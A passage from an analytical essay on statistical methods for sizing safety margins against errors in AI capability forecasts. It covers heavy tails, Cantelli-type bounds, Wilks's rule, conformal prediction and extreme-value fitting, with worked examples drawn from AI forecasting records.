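Something similar happens with the AI Digest survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, Epoch AI reports results that were 20 points above the median forecast on Cybench, 12.6 above on OSWorld, 0.7 above on FrontierMath and 7.1 below on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of these four errors is 12 points. SWE-bench Verified contributes slightly more to it than Cybench does, because its error is slightly farther from the average of 6.6 points. But of the two, only Cybench would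 have left a planner with less time than expected, because its result was above the forecast.

Records of AI forecasts contain other cases where progress was slower than predicted, which could enlarge a margin in this way. Alexander found in 2023 that Angry Birds, which was late, was the only milestone to have fallen outside the ranges in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. *2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, so a standard deviation taken from them would mainly measure how far AI fell short of predictions.

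One partial remedy is to measure the spread from the early errors alone, by averaging their squares and taking the square root. This gives 17.0 months for the exponential errors that lean early and 7.8 for the reversed set. Multiplying by 1.645 gives margins of 27.9 and 12.8 months, reasonably close to the 23.9 and 11.4 needed at the 5% level. But at the 1% level, the method gives a margin of 39.5 months for the early-leaning set, where 43.3 are needed. The spread of the early errors shows which side is more dangerous, but choosing a margin still requires knowledge of the tail.

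### Heavy tails

Heavy tails alone can make a 5% margin too large. *Student's t distribution* with 3 degrees of freedom is symmetrical like the normal, but has much heavier tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it has these multipliers:

| Miss probability | Normal | Student's t | Margin, normal | Margin, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 1.36 | 19.7 months | 16.3 months |
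| 1% | 2.326 | 2.62 | 27.9 months | 31.5 months |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 5.90 | 37.1 months | 70.8 months |

With a margin below about 2.1 standard deviations, or 25 months, the heavy-tailed distribution produces fewer misses than the normal distribution. With a larger margin it produces more, five times as many at three standard deviations and nearly a hundred times as many at four.

As with rare breaks in a trend, a few enormous errors account for much of the standard deviation. Under this t distribution, only 1.4% of errors are more than three standard deviations from zero in either direction, but they account for 40% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Under the normal distribution, errors that large account for 3%. Because the two distributions have the same standard deviation, the other errors must be smaller under the t distribution. Half of all errors are within 5.3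 months of zero, compared with 8.1 months under the normal.

This makes heavy tails look harmless at a 5% risk, but only to a planner who knows the true standard deviation. A record of ten independent errors has an 87% chance of containing none of those very large errors, and the standard deviation calculated from such a record would be around 9.4 months instead of 12. A 5% margin based on that lower figure fails 5.6% of the time, and a 1% margin fails 2.6% of the time.

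### How late the safeguard is after a miss

The *average shortfall* is the average number of months by which the error exceeds the margin, counting only the cases in which the margin fails. It distinguishes a safeguard that is a week late from one that is two years late, whereas a miss probability treats both the same.

Suppose the planner knows the true distribution and sets the margin for a 5% risk. When the margin fails, the average shortfall is 5 months if errors are normal and 12 months if they are exponential. Increasing the margin to the 1% level cuts the normal shortfall to about 4 months. The exponential shortfall stays at 12 months however large the margin is, because the excess over any margin has the same distribution. Under Student's t, the larger margin makes failures rarer but increases their average shortfall from 10.5 months to 17.

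The next table shows what happens to a planner who uses the normal margin of 19.7 months whatever the true distribution:

| True errors (standard deviation 12 months) | Margin needed for 5% | Chance that 19.7 months fails | Average shortfall when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no bias | 19.7 months | 5.0% | 5 months |
| Normal, 6 months early on average | 25.7 months | 12.6% | 6 months |
| Exponential, skewed early | 23.9 months | 7.1% | 12 months |
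| Student's t, no bias or skew | 16.3 months | 3.3% | 12 months |
| Exponential, skewed late | 11.4 months | 0% | – |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the average time without protection per safeguard, which is about 0.25 months for normal errors and 0.39 for Student's t. The heavy-tailed errors therefore leave the public unprotected for longer overall, even though they cause fewer misses. The early-skewed errors give 0.85 months and the biased ones 0.75. Which of those two is worse depends on whether harm grows in proportion to the delay. If a capability becomes much more dangerous once it has spread to many users, one 12-month gap may be worse than two 6-month gaps.

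### Standard deviations from a quiet period

So far the planner has usually had the right standard deviation. A wrong one can raise the failure rate more than a wrong shape can. If the true standard deviation is 12 months but the planner uses 6, the margin meant to fail 5% of the time is 9.9 months and fails 20.5% of the time, even if the errors are normal. The margin meant to fail 1% of the time fails 12.2% of the time. None of the changes of shape above raised the failure rate nearly that much at either level.

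Forecast errors measured while progress is steady tend to have a small standard deviation. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A capability that needs a tenfold increase would take 25 months at the old pace but 12 at the new one, so it would arrive 13 months early. Suppose a planner had compared earlier forecasts with events and found a standard deviation of 4 months. A 13-month error would then look like a one-in-2,000 event, and margins meant to fail 5% of the time (6.6 months) or 1% of the time (9.3 months) would both be too short. The planner may have calculated the standard deviation correctly, but from a period with no change of pace.

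A longer record doesn't necessarily reveal the change in pace. When METR enlarged its set of test tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell to 131 days. But *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the doubling time over the whole record since GPT-2 was still 196 days. An average over many years mixes slow years with fast ones, so it responds slowly when the pace changes.

Forecasters also cannot safely assume that the pace will soon return to normal. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on trial-and-error training. But in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. A margin based on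 errors measured since 2024 could therefore also be too small.

A quiet period can end in a single day. In Steinhardt's forecasting contest, the forecast for MATH looked too high until June 30, 2022, the date it was for. That day, a score of 50.3% came out, far above the forecast. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, calls the timing a coincidence, but if the score had come out a day later, the record would have shown a small overestimate instead of a huge underestimate.

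### Overconfident ranges

Planners with no record of past forecast errors can ask forecasters how uncertain they are, often by requesting a range of dates that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer. If the forecaster divides the remaining 10% equally between the two sides, the early end of the range gives a 5% margin directly. If the distribution is normal, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by 3.29 (twice 1.645).

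Both methods fail if the ranges are too narrow. The table assumes that errors are normal and unbiased, and that the forecasters' 90% ranges imply a standard deviation of 12 months:

| Share of "90%" ranges that contain the result | True standard deviation | Chance that 19.7 months fails | Margin needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.0 months | 5% | 19.7 months |
| 80% | 15.4 months | 10% | 25.3 months |
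| 70% | 19.0 months | 15% | 31.3 months |
| 60% | 23.5 months | 20% | 38.6 months |
| 50% | 29.3 months | 25% | 48.1 months |

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the researcher Nicholas Carlini invites readers to test their forecasts on about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability that something will happen, and half ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. Participants can choose to receive an email every January from 2026 to 2030 showing their predictions and how they have held up. Carlini created the test because many people hold very confident opinions about AI's future but, in Carlini's view, would have been just as confident five years earlier and completely wrong.

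The format suits the planning problem because a scorer can count results above and below the ranges separately. But 15 ranges per person is a small sample. A participant with perfect judgment would miss one or two on average, and would miss four or more about 6% of the time by chance. Adding participants doesn't solve this, because they all answer the same questions and one surprising year could make most of them miss.

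In an early study, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon found that the crowd's forecast ranges were much too narrow. The study covered 16 questions about quantities such as the number of computers above a given speed. Half the results should have fallen between the 25% and 75% points of the crowd's forecast, but only two did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly only about once in 480 tries. Of the 14 misses, eight were toward faster or less safe progress than forecast and six were toward slower or safer progress. Correcting for bias would therefore have helped little, and the ranges needed to be wider on both sides.

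The same forecasters did better on yes-or-no questions, where they were about as confident as they should have been. Their date forecasts also showed no sign of too many very early arrivals. Of the 41 events in the date questions, five had happened before the crowd's 25% date, and about ten should eventually do so if the forecasts are well calibrated.

Hypermind, the forecasting platform that ran Steinhardt's contest, made some ranges too narrow by limiting the standard deviation that participants could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???" Lifland later thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% range, at least for Lifland's own forecast. The MATH result would very likely have stayed outside. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about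 $2,500 for a prediction without such limits. The MATH result of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, four years later.

The upper ends of the ranges were also a problem in the 2022 forecasting tournament. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) looks at the 2024 scores that superforecasters and experts had each given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave the superforecasters' score on MATH a 25% chance of being exceeded and the experts' score a 15% chance. On MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. This compares one forecast with another rather than with the results, but the later forecast was made with another year of information. Steinhardt's own 5% score for MATH did better, with a 7% chance of being exceeded. Steinhardt credits practice, saying that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

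Other groups have judged their uncertainty well. In the AI Digest survey, 81% of the 80% ranges for benchmarks contained the result. In January, Cotra gave a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours for METR's longest time horizon, and the November figure was 27 hours. Overconfidence evidently depends on the forecasters, the questions and the software, so it makes more sense for a planner to check how often results came earlier than the same forecasters' past ranges allowed than to widen every range by a fixed factor.

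These faults can also combine. Suppose the errors are exponential, capabilities arrive 6 months early on average, and the planner uses a standard deviation of 8 months instead of the true 12. The supposed 5% margin is then 13.2 months and fails 20% of the time. The supposed 1% margin fails 13% of the time.

### Margins that work for any shape

Mathematicians can guarantee a miss probability without knowing the shape of the distribution, as long as the average and the standard deviation are correct. The guarantee comes from *Cantelli's inequality*, published in 1928. Let Z be the error's distance above its average, in standard deviations. For any positive v,

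$$P(Z \ge v) \le \frac{1}{1 + v^2}$$

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Consider the quantity

$$\left(\frac{1 + vZ}{1 + v^2}\right)^2$$

The quantity (1 + vZ)²/(1 + v²)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z is at least v. Its average is therefore at least the probability that Z is at least v. Because Z has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, the average of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v². Dividing by (1 + v²)² shows that the probability is at most 1/(1 + v²).

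We solve for v and find that a margin of √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations limits the miss probability to ε. For 5% this is √19, or 4.36 standard deviations, which is 52.3 months in the running example. For 1% it is 9.95 standard deviations, or almost ten years. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013), which applies the inequality to investment losses, notes that it broadly gives three to four times the figure for a normal distribution. Here the ratio is 2.7 at 5% and 4.3 at 1%.

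*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that no formula using only the average and the standard deviation can give a smaller margin with the same guarantee, because some distribution reaches the limit. At the 5% level, that distribution has 95% of capabilities arriving exactly 2.8 months late and the other 5% arriving exactly 52.3 months early. The extra margin is there to cover this case, even though nobody expects forecast errors to look like this.

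A mild assumption removes much of the excess. Suppose the distribution has a single peak, so that errors become steadily less common as they get further from the most common value on either side. Ion and colleagues show that for v of at least √(5/3), or about 1.3,

$$P(Z \ge v) \le \frac{4}{9} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + v^2}$$

The factor 4/9 goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1823. Any single-peaked distribution is a mixture of flat ones that each start at the peak. If the peak is at zero and the average squared error is 1, a flat piece from 0 to c has an average square of c²/3, so it can hold at most 3/c² of the probability. The fraction of that piece beyond v is 1 − v/c. The product of these two numbers is largest when c is 1.5 times v, where it equals 4/(9v²). In 1980 Vysochanskii and Petunin extended this result to distributions whose peak isn't at zero, for large enough v. Applying their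 version to Z + 1/v gives the inequality above.

If the distribution of errors has a single peak, the multiplier falls to √(4/(9ε) − 1). *Peak Value-at-Risk Estimation of Stochastic Processes using Occupation Measures* (2023) gives this formula for a miss probability ε of up to one in six. With a standard deviation of 12 months, the margin is 2.81 standard deviations, or 33.7 months, at 5%, and 6.59 standard deviations, or 79 months, at 1%. But arrival errors may have more than one peak. When a forecaster picks a date halfway between an old trend and a new one, the errors cluster on both sides of zero, and this smaller margin is not guaranteed to keep the miss probability below ε.

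The usual multiplier, which gives a margin of 19.7 months, depends on the errors being normal, or at least close to normal in the tail. If we know only that their distribution is symmetrical and single-peaked, Ion and colleagues' limits imply a 5% multiplier of 2.11, or 25.3 months.

Few planners could start early enough to use the guaranteed margins. For a safeguard that takes 12 months to build and a capability forecast for December 2028, Cantelli's 5% margin would have required work to begin in August 2023, and the 1% margin around the beginning of 2018. Nobody could have known then what the safeguard needed to do, and the forecast probably didn't exist. On a two-year forecast, both margins are longer than the forecast horizon, so the planner would have to start immediately.

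The inequalities are more useful for judging a margin that the planner can afford:

| Margin | If errors are normal | If exponential, skewed early | At most, with a single peak | At most, with any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15.9% | 13.5% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 24 months | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 20% |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 10% |

If the distribution of forecast errors has a single peak and a standard deviation of 12 months, a planner with a two-year margin can say that the risk is below 9% without assuming a particular curve. If the true standard deviation is 24 months, the margin is only one standard deviation, and the upper limit on the risk rises to 33%.

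## How can the tail be estimated from a few dozen past errors?

Planners don't know the true distribution of forecast errors. At best they have perhaps a few dozen past errors, from which they must estimate a margin that only 5% or 1% of future errors will exceed. The simplest method ranks the past errors by size and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution, but it needs a long list. Planners with a shorter list have to add assumptions about the tail.

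### The largest past error as a margin

Suppose a planner sets the margin equal to the largest of n past errors. The next error makes n + 1 in total. If the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, then each of the n + 1 has the same chance of being the largest. The miss probability is therefore

$$P(E_{n+1} > \text{largest of } E_1, \dots, E_n) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

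A margin with a 5% miss probability requires 19 past errors, and one with a 1% miss probability requires 99. The largest of the ten invented errors in the first section was 23 months, so a 23-month margin has a miss probability of 1/11, or 9%. The planner can't get a lower figure from ten errors without assuming something about the shape of the tail.

With a longer list, the planner can set the margin at the kth largest of n past errors. The next error will exceed that margin with probability k/(n + 1). For example, the second largest of 39 errors has a 5% chance of being exceeded, and it depends less on a single extreme case than the largest error does.

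Overdue capabilities count toward n even though their final errors are unknown. If the largest early error is 23 months, a capability that is already two months late cannot have a larger one. Twelve arrivals and seven overdue capabilities therefore give n = 19, as long as the planner chose the list before knowing which capabilities would arrive.

### Wilks's 59 observations

The 5% miss probability is an average over all the lists of 19 errors that the planner might have had. If the errors in the planner's list happen to be unusually small, the margin will be too small, and the planner can't tell. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks calculated how long a list must be to make this unlikely.

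Let q be the 95% quantile. Each past error has a 95% chance of being below q, so if the errors are independent, all n are below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Only then is the largest past error too small a margin. To keep the chance of this to 5%, we need

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The planner therefore needs 59 errors. With only 19, the margin has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of being too small, and a 10% chance of having a true miss probability above 11%.

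| Intended miss probability | Errors needed to achieve it on average | Errors needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The German nuclear safety institute introduced Wilks's formula to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Engineers can get a sample of 59 by running a computer model of a reactor repeatedly, but forecasters have to wait for each capability to arrive before they can measure an error.

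Even 59 observations don't determine the margin precisely. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a simulation of 1,000 samples of 59 observations each. The largest value covered 95% of the distribution in about 940 samples, close to the 952 expected. But the largest value in the first sample was about 45, and 234 samples had a higher one, so a planner who set the margin from the first sample could easily have found it too short after drawing a second.

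Ranks are also whole numbers, which wastes some of the data. A planner with 59 to 92 errors has to use the largest, because the second largest becomes a safe choice only at 93. With 92 errors, using the largest gives 99% confidence when the planner asked for only 95%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation of Wilks's method because the limits are often more extreme than necessary, particularly in small and moderate samples.

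### Conformal prediction and drift

*Conformal prediction* applies the same ranking argument to the errors of any forecasting method. The planner takes past errors not used to build the forecast, sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of errors and α is the intended miss probability. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version, which ranks errors by absolute size. A planner setting a safety margin should rank the signed errors instead, so that late arrivals don't enlarge it.

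If the list is too short, the rule gives no usable answer. With 18 errors and a 5% target, the limit would be the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the limit is then infinite by convention, which guarantees coverage but gives the user no information. A planner who used an infinite margin would have to start work immediately.

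The guarantee has the same weakness as the 19-error rule, which is that the true coverage varies from one list of errors to another. Pasche and colleagues and *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026), which discusses Wilks's problem, give the same probability distribution for this coverage. If the margin is the largest of n errors, the chance that the true coverage is below c is cⁿ, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

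Both methods depend on the next error being like the past ones. Suppose 19 errors came from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 12 months. If progress then speeds up and the next error's distribution shifts six months earlier, the chance that this error exceeds the largest past one rises from 5% to about 12%.

Barber and colleagues show how much a drift can cost. Give the ith past error a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and let dᵢ measure how much the distribution of the whole record changes if that error and the next one trade places (the *total variation distance*, which is 0 for no change and 1 for a complete one). Then

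$$P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{1 + \sum w_i}$$

For the six-month shift, dᵢ is at most 0.36. With equal weights, the formula guarantees only that the miss probability is below 39%, although the true figure is 12%. The guarantee is loose here because it holds for every kind of drift and this one is mild. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a similar result for models that keep learning from new data, but its bound starts from a miss probability of 2α, or 10% for a planner who aimed for 5%.

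The weights should favor past errors that resemble the next one, which usually means recent errors. On data about electricity use in Australia, coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage from the weighted version stayed close to it. But weighting reduces the effective number of past errors. A finite margin with a 5% miss probability needs weights that add up to at least 19. If each error counts 10% less than the one after it, the weights add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …, which never exceeds 9, so even an endless record couldn't give a miss probability below 10%. Rapid drift calls for steep discounting like this, so a planner who expects it can't get a small miss probability from ranks alone.

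### A normal distribution with few errors

The opposite approach is to assume a shape for the whole distribution, such as the normal. The multiplier of 1.645 is right only if the planner knows the true average and standard deviation. With a short list, the planner has to estimate both, which adds two sources of error.

Let Ē be the average of n past errors and s their standard deviation. The next error differs from Ē partly because it varies around the true average, with variance σ², and partly because Ē itself misses the true average, with variance σ²/n. The difference therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Dividing by s instead of the unknown σ turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The margin is

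$$m = \bar{E} + t_{n-1,\,1-\alpha}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

For ten errors and α = 5%, t is 1.833 and the square root is 1.049, so the multiplier is 1.92 instead of 1.645.

| Past errors | Multiplier for 5% | Multiplier for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.96 |
| 20 | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| 40 | 1.71 | 2.46 |
| Average and standard deviation known | 1.645 | 2.326 |

For the ten invented errors, the correction raises the 5% margin from 16.2 to 18.4 months and the 1% margin from 21.6 to 26.7 months. A planner who has ten past errors and ignores the correction will be late 7.6% of the time with the 5% margin and 2.7% of the time with the 1% margin, even if the errors are normally distributed.

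The cause is the curve of the tail. Making a margin three months too short adds more risk than making it three months too long removes, so mistakes that cancel in months don't cancel in risk. Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, proves that under mild conditions any unbiased estimate of a tail quantile is exceeded too often. For exponential errors, the exact multiple of the average is

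$$n\left(\alpha^{-1/n} - 1\right)$$

When the average error is estimated from ten past errors, a limit with a 1% chance of being exceeded has to be 5.8 times that average. If the true average were known, 4.6 times would be enough. Using 4.6 with the estimated average raises the chance of exceeding the limit to 2.3%. Johnston finds that the uncorrected estimate needs at least 250 observations to work well at high quantiles.

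These corrections account for uncertainty in the average and standard deviation, but not in the shape of the distribution. Ranking ten errors can't support a margin below 9%, while the normal formula gives a 1% margin from the same ten errors. The formula can go below 9% only because it assumes that the tail is normal.

### Modelling only the largest errors

*Extreme-value theory* assumes less. It describes the tail alone and ignores the shape of the rest of the distribution.

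The planner first picks a high error threshold u, such as 12 months, that most errors fall below. This is unrelated to a capability threshold. For each error E above u, the planner keeps only the *excess*, E − u. If u is 12 months, an error of 19 months has an excess of 7 months.

A theorem proved by Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 then says what the excesses look like. For nearly all the distributions used in practice, their distribution gets closer to one family of curves as u rises, whatever the original distribution was. This family is the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

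$$P(E - u > x \mid E > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ (no longer the standard deviation) sets the typical size of an excess. The shape parameter ξ determines how fast the tail falls:

- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ and no larger error is possible.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power law. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3.

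The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in theory, but it approaches that limit very slowly. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that its ξ is negative in practice, and that fits to normal data give a negative value.

If k of n past errors exceed u, the chance of exceeding u is about k/n. Multiplying this by the generalized Pareto probability, setting the result equal to α and solving for the margin gives

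$$m = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n\alpha}{k}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

or u + σ ln(k/(nα)) when ξ is zero.

Suppose 8 of 40 errors exceed 12 months and σ is 6 months. For a 1% miss probability, nα/k is 40 × 0.01/8 = 0.05. With ξ = 0, the margin is 12 + 6 × ln 20, or 30 months. The table gives the results for other values:

| Miss probability | ξ = −0.3 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
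| 5% | 19 months | 20 months | 22 months |
| 1% | 24 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 0.1% | 28 months | 44 months | 90 months |

The three margins are almost the same at 5%, because about two of the 40 past errors should be that large and the formula barely extrapolates beyond the data. At 0.1% it extrapolates far beyond them, so the margin depends almost entirely on ξ.

The shape also affects how late the safeguard is after a miss. Above any higher level m, the excesses still follow a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ, and their average is

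$$\frac{\sigma + \xi(m - u)}{1 - \xi}$$

When one of the three 1% margins fails, the public is unprotected for an average of 2 months if ξ is −0.3, 6 months if ξ is 0, and 21 months if ξ is 0.3.

### Eight excesses are too few to find ξ

The usual way to fit the curve, *maximum likelihood*, chooses the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about

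$$\frac{1 + \xi}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For eight excesses and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.35. Estimates of −0.3 and 0.3 are both within one standard error of the true value, so eight excesses are too few to distinguish a margin of 24 months from one of 41. A planner would need about 45 excesses to put an estimate of 0.3 two standard errors from zero. If a fifth of errors exceed the threshold, getting 45 excesses requires more than 220 past errors.

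The three margins exaggerate the uncertainty in one respect, because they keep σ at 6 months while ξ changes. In a real fit, σ and ξ have to match the same data. If the eight excesses average 6 months, a higher ξ goes with a lower σ, and the 1% margins become 27, 30 and 32 months. But the average of eight excesses is uncertain by about 2 months, and even if it were exact, the 0.1% margins would still run from 33 to 67 months.

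Small samples also bias tail estimates toward underestimating extreme errors. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, ran 13,000 simulations with samples of 20 to 50 excesses. Estimates of ξ tended to be too low and estimates of σ too high. The high σ partly offset the low ξ, but predictions far into the tail still tended to underestimate extreme events. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) also reports underestimation in forecasts that treat the fitted ξ and σ as the true values.

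Belzile and Davison discuss the rainfall that caused landslides in the Venezuelan state of Vargas in December 1999 and killed an estimated 30,000 people. About 911 mm fell in three days. In an earlier analysis, fitted to the wettest day of each year up to 1998, such an event was expected only once in about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. Belzile and Davison also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 142 days before the disaster with more than 27 mm of rain. They estimated that the wettest day in 50 years would typically bring 148 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval extends 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it, so a symmetric one would have understated the danger. The interval was this wide even with 142 data points, far more than any short list of arrival errors contains.

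### Where the tail begins

The theorem holds for very high thresholds, but a high threshold leaves few errors to fit. A lower threshold leaves more, but may include ordinary errors that are little help in estimating extreme ones. Belzile and Davison's 2026 review suggests a minimum of about 20 excesses. With 40 errors, that would put the threshold at the median, which is probably too low to separate the tail from ordinary errors. Getting 20 excesses from only the largest fifth of errors would take 100 errors.

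The review compares more than 40 ways to choose the threshold and finds none that is best across all distributions. In simulations, Belzile and Davison also picked the threshold that gave the most accurate result for each sample, which they could do only because they knew the true answer. That threshold usually left between 10% and 13% of the data above it. In most real data, there is no correct threshold because the tail begins gradually.

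The choice of threshold matters more for some methods than for others. The review applies most of the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padua between 1878 and 2016. It uses them to estimate the 100-year level, the amount that the wettest day of a year exceeds once a century on average. Procedures that fitted a generalized Pareto distribution used thresholds from 14 to 53 mm, but their estimates were all between 108 and 125 mm. Procedures based mostly on the Hill estimator, a simpler formula for ξ, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm.

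A planner can check this kind of sensitivity by repeating the fit at several thresholds. If the margin changes from 25 to 40 months when the threshold moves from 10 to 14, the data don't determine the margin. Stable results are weaker evidence than they look, because the fits use mostly the same errors.

### The Hill estimator and L-moments

The *Hill estimator*, from 1975, is the average logarithm of the ratio between each large error and the threshold:

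$$\hat{\xi} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{E_i}{u}$$

The Hill estimator has a standard error of only ξ/√k, which is an advantage when the list of errors is short, but it works only for power-law tails. It averages the logarithms of ratios that are all above 1, so its estimate of ξ is always positive, even when the true tail has an end point.

The Hill estimate also changes when every error shifts by the same amount. With a threshold of 12 months and three larger errors of 16, 20 and 32 months, the estimate is 0.59. If the forecasters had named every date six months sooner, the threshold would be 6 and the errors 10, 14 and 26. The gaps between them would be the same, but the estimate would rise to 0.94. Correcting the bias in a set of forecasts in this way would therefore seem to make their tail heavier.

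Hydrologists often use *L-moments*, which don't have this problem. For the generalized Pareto distribution, the method needs two averages, the mean excess λ₁ and half the mean difference between two excesses chosen at random, λ₂:

$$\xi = 2 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}, \qquad \sigma = \lambda_1(1 - \xi)$$

Suppose the eight errors above 12 months are 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 22 and 28. Their excesses average 6 months, and the average difference between any two is 5.64 months, so λ₂ is 2.82. This gives ξ = −0.13, σ = 6.8 and a 1% margin of 29 months. If the capability with the largest error had arrived eight months sooner, that error would be 36 months, ξ would be 0.17 and the margin would be 35 months. The fitted tail would then be a power law rather than a tail with an end point.

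One extreme error affects L-moments less than it affects the standard deviation, because L-moments don't square the errors. *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models* (2021) used them for flood data because maximum likelihood sometimes fails to give an answer in small samples and another common method often underestimates ξ when ξ is above 0.3. In simulations with samples of 30 and 100, *Estimation for models defined by conditions on their L-moments* (2014) found that L-moments estimated the shape well and maximum likelihood estimated the scale well.

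No estimator is best in all cases. In *On fitting the Lomax distribution*, Nombebe, Allison and colleagues (2022) compared several estimators for the generalized Pareto distribution with positive ξ. They recommend a method that minimizes the distance between the fitted curve and the data for smaller samples, and a less biased version of maximum likelihood for larger ones. A better estimator can reduce avoidable error, but it can't make eight excesses as informative as 45.

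### Using outside information about ξ

A planner can bring in knowledge from other fields. Belzile and Davison write that estimates of ξ in applications are rarely below −0.3 and very often close to zero. Suppose the planner turns this into a starting belief that ξ is normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Eight excesses then give an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.35. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of

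$$0.3 \times \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.07$$

With σ at 6, the 1% margin falls from 41 to 32 months. About three-quarters of the estimate comes from the starting belief and a quarter from the errors. With 100 excesses, the errors would account for 80%. The method is reliable only if the comparison behind it is sound, and knowledge of floods and storms may not apply to technology forecasts.

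The planner can also average over several values of the shape parameter ξ instead of choosing one. If −0.3, 0 and 0.3 are equally likely and σ is 6, a 31-month margin has an average miss probability of 1%. Reducing that probability to 0.1% requires a 63-month margin. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from ξ = 0.3, so a very cautious planner can't ignore a heavy tail just because it is one of three possibilities.

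The choice of prior belief also affects the estimate. In simulations of storm data, *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* found that treating all values of ξ and the logarithm of the scale as equally plausible overpredicted large events, while a standard alternative, the Jeffreys prior, underpredicted them. The differences were fairly small, and both priors did much better than ignoring the uncertainty.

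### The calendar limit and the sign of ξ

Unlike floods, early arrival errors have a known upper limit, because the calendar limit keeps them below the forecast horizon H. For errors measured in months at a fixed horizon, ξ therefore can't be positive. It will generally be negative, though it can be zero if arrivals become extremely rare close to the limit, as they do when waiting times are lognormal.

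If the generalized Pareto curve holds all the way to the limit, its end point u − σ/ξ must equal H. That gives the shape without any estimation:

$$\xi = -\frac{\sigma}{H - u}$$

| Forecast horizon | ξ if u = 12 and σ = 6 | 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −0.50 | 21 months |
| 3 years | −0.25 | 25 months |
| 5 years | −0.125 | 27 months |
| 10 years | −0.06 | 29 months |

Compared with an exponential tail, the limit lowers the margin by 9 months for the two-year forecast but makes almost no difference for the ten-year forecast, because it is too far away. A negative ξ therefore isn't a reason to use a smaller margin for long forecasts. The scale would probably also be larger for longer horizons, which would raise the margin.

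The Hill estimator is misleading for early errors in months because it can only give positive values of ξ. A planner can instead fit the tail of the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual waiting time, which has no upper limit. If that tail is exponential with scale s, the errors in months have ξ = −s, so the two approaches agree once the planner converts the result back to months.

### Pooling related forecasts

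Hydrologists face the same problem with rivers that have short records, and they often solve it by combining the records of similar rivers. They divide each river's floods by that river's typical flood, then assume that the scaled floods all follow one curve. This lets them estimate ξ from all the records together while keeping a separate scale for each river.

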